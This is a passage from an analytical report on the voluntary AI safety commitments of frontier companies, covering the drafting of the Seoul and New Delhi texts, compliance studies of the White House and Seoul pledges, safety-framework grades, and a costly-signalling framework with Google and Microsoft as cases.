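The newer part of the Seoul text also resembles existing company policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by then, Google DeepMind only days before the summit. This is the clearest case of companies shaping a summit commitment, because these three had developed the method that all sixteen companies promised to follow. The text required new work from companies without a framework. The resemblance does not prove that the three companies wrote the text. The British government had recommended a similar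 approach before Bletchley, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the commitments "industry-led" but also describes how the British and South Korean governments sought out the developers.

The evidence on who drafted the New Delhi commitments is more direct. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, the Indian government drew them up and thirteen companies endorsed them. Bhatia and colleagues credit the language promise to years of work by researchers and civil society groups. But some companies were already doing related work. Anthropic had been publishing reports on the use of Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT conversations that September. During the summit, Anthropic also announced work with Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. So even if the government wrote the commitments itself, it could have chosen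 promises that companies would find easy to accept.

By contrast, according to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the White House accord of September 2026.

### The freedom not to sign

At least seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories did not sign in New Delhi. The Asia Group's list of New Delhi signatories omits nine of them: G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. If there were thirteen signatories in all, the list is missing two names, so at most two of the nine could have signed. G42 announced a supercomputer project in India around the time of the summit, so a company could do business there without joining the pledge. Some of the others may not have been invited to sign.

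A host is in a weak position when it wants well-known companies on stage but they lose little by staying away. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier development is concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, so other countries cannot force a global conversation. India has more to offer than most because it is the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*. But the voluntary commitments did not make access to that market depend on a company's conduct.

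No public evidence shows a company threatening to stay away unless a host changed the text. Governments' objections are better documented. Britain explained why it would not sign in Paris, and DGA Group reports that the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration but withheld support for parts it thought duplicated United Nations work.

### Wording that everyone can accept

The numbered promises in the Seoul text include the phrase "as appropriate" four times. It qualifies the promises to assess risks during training, consider outside evaluations, involve governments in setting thresholds and share confidential details with them. The New Delhi text gives companies similar discretion with the word "subset", which covers testing in two languages as well as in two hundred.

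Some of this flexibility is reasonable. The Seoul signatories ranged from Samsung, which makes phones, to Anthropic, which sells access to models, and the science of testing was changing quickly. A detailed rule might have suited one company and made no sense for another. But when every signatory has to agree, the company willing to promise least has the most influence over the minimum commitment. A stricter text might have constrained frontier developers more, even if only six companies had signed it instead of sixteen.

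Loose wording also suits governments that want many signatories, so the wording alone can't show who asked for it. Drafts marked with each side's changes would show this.

### Did investment replace safety promises?

Companies and governments now use the summits to announce business deals. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a showcase for American technology companies, though the summits began as a forum on safety. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group, and Anthropic with Infosys, a large Indian software company.

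Less of this money came from frontier developers than the headline figures suggest. Indian officials confirmed commitments of more than $250 billion, according to The Asia Group. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, accounted for $210 billion of the pledges The Asia Group lists, and neither is on its list of signatories. Microsoft's $50 billion was an existing commitment covering the whole Global South, and Google repeated an earlier promise of a $15 billion AI hub.

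No source shows that India dropped a safety demand in return for investment. The deals may have had a less direct effect, since a host competing for data centres has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that might build them. Investment deals also give a government something to celebrate if the safety promises are weak. Without evidence from the negotiations, it is hard to tell whether the deals influenced India's position or the government cared more about investment from the start.

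### Did governments change their own priorities?

The shift away from safety is easiest to see in the states' declarations. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Companies might have lobbied for the change, but governments had strong reasons of their own.

The American position changed after Trump took office in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit. In his Paris speech, Vance argued that when large established companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would mostly protect those companies. Anthropic's chief executive wanted more attention to safety, so Vance's argument is unlikely to have come from that company. A year later in New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Other technology companies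 and investors opposed regulation and had close ties to the administration, so industry may still have influenced the American position, though in Washington and long before anyone drafted a summit text.

India's government wanted AI that worked in Indian languages and reached farmers, schools and clinics, and DW reported that it also wanted a say in how AI affects developing countries. A second Brookings analysis, on the New Delhi summit, attributes the shift in focus from safety to wider use of AI to a desire in much of the world to share in the technology and a fear of being excluded. These motives explain the language promise better than company pressure does, because companies had less to gain from publicly promising to test their products in languages where they perform badly.

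The Indian government did not get everything it wanted, however. DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that the final declaration omits the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech. DGA Group attributes the softening to external pressure but does not name the source. The United States is a plausible source, given its opposition to international rules, but this evidence does not show that any company was behind the renaming.

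Competition with China also gave governments a reason to favour growth over restraint. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, and Kratsios offered American technology to countries that wanted more control over their own AI. China sent few people to New Delhi, though that may partly reflect the summit falling in the week of Chinese New Year. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, but their rivalry probably made a binding limit on frontier models harder to discuss, because neither country would want to restrain its own companies alone. In March 2025, OpenAI also cited competition from China when it asked the American government for relief from state AI laws. The request came a month after Vance's speech, so it cannot explain what he said, but it shows how a company can reinforce a priority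 that a government already has.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is further evidence that the host's choice of subject affects what companies promise. When Macron asked for promises on safety, four major developers signed, including three that had promised usage statistics and language tests in New Delhi nine months earlier. They were evidently willing to sign a safety pledge when a government asked, at least if it was a pledge that critics considered weak.

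Company influence is therefore clearest in how the promises work. The Seoul commitments took their method from existing company frameworks, and existing company reports made the New Delhi promise on usage data easy to keep. Companies probably also contributed to the loose wording of both texts, but governments had reasons to accept it. The new American administration and the aims of the French and Indian hosts better explain why the subject changed between Seoul and New Delhi.

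### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

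Companies will have several ways to influence the agenda of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit. The Swiss government has opened a series of preparatory events to businesses, researchers and civil society. The industry association digitalswitzerland is coordinating a national AI action plan with public bodies, scientists and companies, and expects it to be the main Swiss contribution to the summit. Companies may also help pay for the event, which will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Companies can still influence the agenda by offering expertise or agreeing to attend.

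The Swiss plans published in August 2026 bring back the word "safe", listing "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI as one of two priorities. They mention partnerships and joint approaches but do not announce a new set of company commitments. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, called for international rules on extreme risks and for independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, published that November). After the New Delhi summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that countries should turn voluntary agreements into binding law (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

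The New Delhi signatories have until the Geneva summit to publish their usage statistics. The Swiss hosts could then list the companies that have done so and ask the Seoul signatories for their current safety frameworks, without needing a new agreement.

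## Have the companies done what they promised?

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 named anyone to check whether companies kept them. Academics and non-profit groups have done most of the checking, mainly by reading what the companies publish. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can document most of what they promised the White House, while Apple can document very little. Companies also publish much more about what their models can do than about how they protect those models or what safety tests found.

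### The eight White House commitments

The most detailed check of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers all sixteen signatories and what they had published by 31 December 2024. The companies had promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a system to find its weaknesses
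2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them a bounty
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses
7. make research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, a priority
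8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

The White House text does not specify how much a company must do to keep each promise, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from it into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. For the promise about weights, they asked three questions: does the company store the weights securely, does it have a programme to detect insider threats, and does it limit access to staff who need it?

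A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. For questions about a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship. Two researchers, working separately, scored each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest.

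OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What its documents lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | A full description of the model's limits; a list of appropriate uses |
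| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Evidence that it empowers a trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | A programme to help citizens understand AI |

Some of these scoring decisions were close. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund to educate voters and vulnerable communities about AI. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact. OpenAI also lost a point because its usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones.

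The scoring gives more weight to promises with more phrases in them. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points, and reporting by outsiders for two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average company's score would fall from 52 to 49 per cent, and OpenAI would score 85 per cent.

Apple had the lowest score, at 13 per cent. Securing model weights was the commitment with the lowest average score, at 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it. In a later table, the researchers gave Palantir full marks for weight security because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raised the average to 23 per cent and left ten companies at zero, although no company had changed its practices.

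### Early signatories and the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 43 per cent. Both groups had at least fifteen months to comply before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the second group's later start is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Apple joined in July 2024 and had only five months.

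Signing early probably did not cause the difference either. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month of the first White House pledge, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, about the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the first group's business better.

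The companies with high scores competed to build the strongest general models and already employed people to test them. Wealth does not explain the scores well. Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, but Apple scored 13 per cent and Nvidia 50 per cent.

Forum membership also earned points. One of the White House promises was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Wang and colleagues gave Forum members one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points account for about 7 of the 35 percentage points between Forum members and the other companies. Both were given for membership, because outsiders cannot see what members tell each other. Google and OpenAI would still have earned them if Google had discovered a dangerous ability and waited six months to warn OpenAI.

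The table below separates the six Forum members from the other ten companies. The group averages are calculated from the company scores that Wang and colleagues published, but they exclude Palantir's automatic points for weight security.

| Commitment | All sixteen | Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
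| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

The overall averages for red-teaming and outside reporting are low mainly because of companies outside the Forum; most Forum members could document both. Weight security has the lowest score in both groups, so it is the clearest weakness among the frontier developers.

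The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to companies without flagship models that produce sound or images, such as Anthropic and Cohere, which received full marks automatically. The seven companies that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Apple scored zero because it had announced that it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it did so.

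The figure for public reporting also combines very different results. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, and fifteen listed forbidden uses. Only five published safety evaluations covering severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, and only five published results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### Disclosure is not the same as conduct

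A company could keep a promise and still score zero on it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but earned no points for red-teaming, because its documents did not show that the exercises covered the subjects in the pledge. A company that guarded its model weights closely but said nothing about it would also have scored zero on weight security.

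The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited helpful steps but deducted nothing for conduct that worked against those steps.

The pledge's narrow scope makes some of the low scores harder to interpret. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's current flagship, whether or not the pledge covered it. A company that had released nothing stronger since signing could reasonably argue that some of the promises did not yet apply to it.

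The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, but the researchers point out that market forces already encouraged this. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what the companies did differently because of it.

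### What the companies say about their record

Eight of the sixteen signatories have described how they are meeting the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. For example, Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something a company had not already made public. Meta earned points for information sharing through its membership of the Forum instead.

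Salesforce said that it met the promise on outside reporting through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. The programme was meant to prevent AI-powered attacks, but Salesforce did not say whether it covered flaws in the company's own AI systems. A researcher who found a way to make a Salesforce model produce dangerous answers could not tell whether the company would pay for the report.

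Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, so critics have specific claims to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, although they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic has kept its promises.

On the first anniversary of the July 2023 pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review also asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or help for outsiders who wanted to report flaws. The two reviews used different methods, but both relied on what companies chose to disclose, so they could have missed the same things.

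### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed a separate accord on elections at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and more companies joined later. The accord covered deceptive AI-generated audio, video and images, such as a fake recording of a candidate or false instructions on how to vote. The companies promised to develop tools to identify this material, look for it on their platforms, respond to it and tell the public about their efforts.

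The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the companies' record in early 2025. The companies had reported a range of measures, but the accord did not include a standard way to report progress or any independent check. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the companies' own accounts, as with the White House commitments.

The accord had an advantage over most AI pledges because it concerned the elections of a single year, so the companies could have published a final account when the year ended. But they had not agreed on what it should contain. A platform could report how many fake videos it had removed without estimating how many it had missed. A small number of known fakes would not prove that the safeguards worked either, because few people might have tried to deceive voters, or most of the fakes might have gone undetected.

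### How many companies published a safety framework?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) later joined the original sixteen.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's updated count. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February. The timing suggests the deadline influenced them, although they could also see that European law would soon require something similar.

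xAI was late with its final version. It had a draft in early 2025 but did not release the finished framework until August, six months after the Paris summit.

The other signatories did not catch up, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve frameworks. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the position of all twenty signatories as follows.

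| | Original sixteen signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM has summarised its existing rules for managing AI but has not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, such as phones. The Seoul promise was about severe risks from frontier models, so whether Samsung's framework fulfils it depends on how strictly one reads the promise.

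Three of the twelve frameworks came before the Seoul pledge, so at most nine companies wrote one because of it. That is still a substantial result for a pledge with no penalty, and it is better evidence of an effect than anything available for the White House commitments.

### What do the frameworks contain?

The Seoul promise called for companies to set risk thresholds and commit to stopping, as well as to publish a document. METR checked which of these elements each framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve documents for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. The table combines both sets of results.

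| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
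| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories have a framework with all three elements, and those six differ in how firmly they promise to stop. Meta, for example, would halt development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but it counts a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's condition might not apply.

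Stelling and colleagues scored companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and assigning responsibility for them. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving language such as "we may consider" lower marks than a firm promise. The median company scored 18 per cent.

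A company can score low without having broken its Seoul promise, because the benchmark includes practices that the Seoul text never required, such as having a senior executive whose main job is managing risk. Stelling and colleagues describe the benchmark as an aspirational standard. They also graded only what companies had written, so a well-run company with a short document could score badly. They disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

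Most companies describe their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to someone planning an attack) without saying how much help is meaningful.

A few companies are more specific. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. xAI describes the harm it wants to prevent as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. But no company states what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A company could therefore release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, or one in ten, without contradicting its framework.

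The frameworks are also vague about safeguards. None of the twelve companies sets a measurable target that an outside tester could check, such as a promise that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous answers will succeed. Most have no process for finding dangers they have not already listed.

Companies do not always follow their own frameworks. xAI's framework included a promise to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits.

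### Grades in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied.

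Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
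| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B- | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- | F |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments does little to predict its grade in the index. Mistral signed them and came last, behind Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed. The index found that Z.ai had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

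These grades measure safety practice in general, so they cannot show directly whether a company kept a promise. One indicator tracks the Seoul commitments, but others cover subjects such as military work, user privacy and lawsuits over chatbots. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute organised that statement itself, and a company could oppose it while keeping every promise it made to a government.

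Changes in grades over time also need careful interpretation. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators, on military use and major incidents, and, for the first time, xAI did not return the survey. The lower grade could reflect worse conduct, less disclosure or the new indicators.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold, a change that bears directly on the Seoul promise. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

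Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies would stop only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. These conditions are a reasonable response to the risk that a rival would keep going, but they make the commitment much weaker than a promise by each company to stop when its own model is too dangerous.

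The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so a company can weaken its framework without breaking them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some earlier changes without a clear justification. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company learned something new about a risk or found its old promise inconvenient.

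### Why do companies keep some promises more than others?

Commercial interest explains part of the pattern. Companies want customers to know what their models can do, and all sixteen White House signatories published this information. They gain less from publishing the results of tests in which a model behaved dangerously, and most did not publish them. Commercial interest may also affect content marking, since companies that sell image generators have reasons to reassure publishers and advertisers.

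Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about security, because a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could be dangerous. But at least one company had documented each of the three measures they looked for. Amazon's later safety framework contains nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards the company uses, while xAI's states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The risk of theft is a weak excuse for publishing almost nothing, though it can justify leaving out some details.

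Some of the low scores were almost inevitable, because the White House gave all sixteen companies essentially the same list of promises even though some had less to protect. Meta, IBM and Nvidia let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so theft matters to them mainly before release. Other companies built few models of their own. This does not explain Google's low score, since Google keeps Gemini's weights private. It could document only one of the three security measures.

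Another defence is that the science of AI safety is too young for firm promises. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. Even if the science is young, companies could therefore improve a good deal by using methods that others in the industry had already adopted.

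The defence is more convincing for analysing and measuring risk than for assigning responsibility for it. Even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 28 per cent on analysis and measurement, so the methods may not exist yet. The same company would score 75 per cent on assigning responsibility, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Anthropic was the only company with a clearly defined executive role for overseeing its framework, and G42 was the only one with a dedicated management committee for risk. Other companies could create similar roles or committees without any scientific advance.

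Companies seem more likely to keep promises that have a deadline and a visible result. Most Seoul signatories published a framework, several in the month it was due. The White House promise to protect model weights had no deadline and produced nothing the public could ask to see. The comparison is imperfect because writing a document is also much cheaper than securing a data centre against spies.

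The largest gap in compliance is between promises that a company can fulfil on its own terms and those that give outsiders some control. A company chooses what to put in a report or safety framework, but it has less control once officials can examine an unreleased model or independent testers can publish their findings. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the White House study's point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

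Bug bounties are a partial exception, since most Forum members had extended theirs to cover flaws in their AI systems. But each company still sets its own rules, and Anthropic's programme was open only to people it invited. In the safety frameworks, outside involvement is usually optional. Only OpenAI and G42 described outside checks on their safeguards against misuse, and neither committed to using them. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

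## How can a real commitment be told from self-presentation?

A company that cared nothing about safety could still have kept several of its promises to the White House, because customers already wanted to know what its models could do. A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave once a promise becomes inconvenient. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying the more general question of how a listener can learn anything from a speaker who has a reason to exaggerate.

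### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "caution is warranted", according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. Altman may well have meant it, but the head of a careless company could have posted the same words just as easily.

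The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can learn from mere talk when the two sides want similar things, and learns less as their interests diverge. A developer that wants the government's help in repairing vulnerable software has little reason to lie about the vulnerability. It has more reason to exaggerate its safeguards to a legislator deciding whether to regulate it.

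A costly signal is an act that a company without the stated intention would find too expensive to copy. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who used it in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works only if the cost differs between the two kinds of company. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any developer, in customers and lighter regulation. Delaying a model for outside tests costs a careful developer 6, because it had planned much of the work anyway, and costs a careless one 14. The careful developer gains 4 by delaying and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful one delays. If the delay cost the careless developer 8, both would delay, and observers could not tell which was careful even though both had spent money.

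A signal can make it more likely that a developer is careful, but it does not prove it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90 per cent of careful developers and 60 per cent of careless ones publish a safety framework, seeing one raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50 to 60 per cent. If 50 per cent of careful developers and 10 per cent of careless ones would hold back a profitable model, seeing a developer do so raises the probability from 50 to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why holding back a profitable model is better evidence of care than publishing a framework.

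The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between accepting a loss immediately and "tying hands", which means making it damaging to back down later. Most pledges are attempts to tie hands. A company gives up little when it makes one, and suffers a loss only if it breaks its word and somebody notices.

### Five tests

This reasoning suggests five questions to ask about any promise.

| Question | What a careless company can do if the answer is no | A promise that would pass |
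|---|---|---|
| Does it require something new? | Carry on as before and take the credit | A company that has never used outside testers agrees to start |
| Is it specific? | Claim success whatever happens | Test results will appear on the day the public gets the model |
| Can outsiders check it? | Break it without anyone noticing | Named testers may publish what they find |
| Does it cost money or time? | Copy it | The company will delay a finished model until it passes |
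| Does it survive when rivals pull ahead? | Keep it only while that is easy | The company will stop even if competitors continue |

A company could pass all five and still do no good, for example by making a precise and expensive promise to run a useless test. It could also fail the novelty question for an honourable reason. Anthropic had a safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so promising one there required nothing new. Its earlier decision to write the framework is the evidence of its commitment.

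### Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and the new model almost certainly qualified, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported.

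Google was also slow to say who had tested the model. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, compiled a timeline of the disclosures. On 9 April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The first model card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

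That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Google had earlier called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. But it told Time magazine that it gave the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute could not have warned of a problem before the public had access.

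Google could defend its conduct partly because the promises were imprecise. Neither pledge gave a deadline in days, and Google had labelled the March version "experimental", although the public could use it. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name its testers. Other companies found different gaps in the promises. Nolan notes, for example, that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

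Google could have kept the promise with little effort. Its researchers had helped invent the model card years earlier, and waiting for this one would have delayed the launch by three weeks at most. Google's decision to launch anyway is evidence that it gave the promise a low priority. The lapse became known only because the promise was easy to check. A company that neglected the security of its model weights could have done more harm without receiving a letter about it.

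Google's reporting has since improved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that test its models, including Gemini 3. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The letter may have contributed, but so may the EU's reporting duties, which took effect the same month the letter appeared.

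Google at first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google announced this on 30 September, but the safety report is dated October. Whether the report was on time depends, again, on what counts as a release.

Google dropped an older promise as competition grew. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google let the contract lapse and said it would not build AI for weapons. The promise was fairly specific and cost Google business, but Google removed it in February 2025, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the other companies that gradually reversed earlier bans on military use.

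### Microsoft

In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that the US government license both the developers of the most capable models and the data centres that run them. He supported licensing again before a Senate committee that September. The proposal was more specific than most corporate statements on regulation, and part of it would have applied to Microsoft's own cloud business, one of the largest in the world. However, it might have been harder on smaller competitors, and a company risks little by calling for a law when no legislature is close to passing one.

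A better test came in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Senators then rejected it by 99 votes to 1. A company that supports regulation can still prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but this ban would have blocked the state laws without creating the national licence that Smith had asked for.

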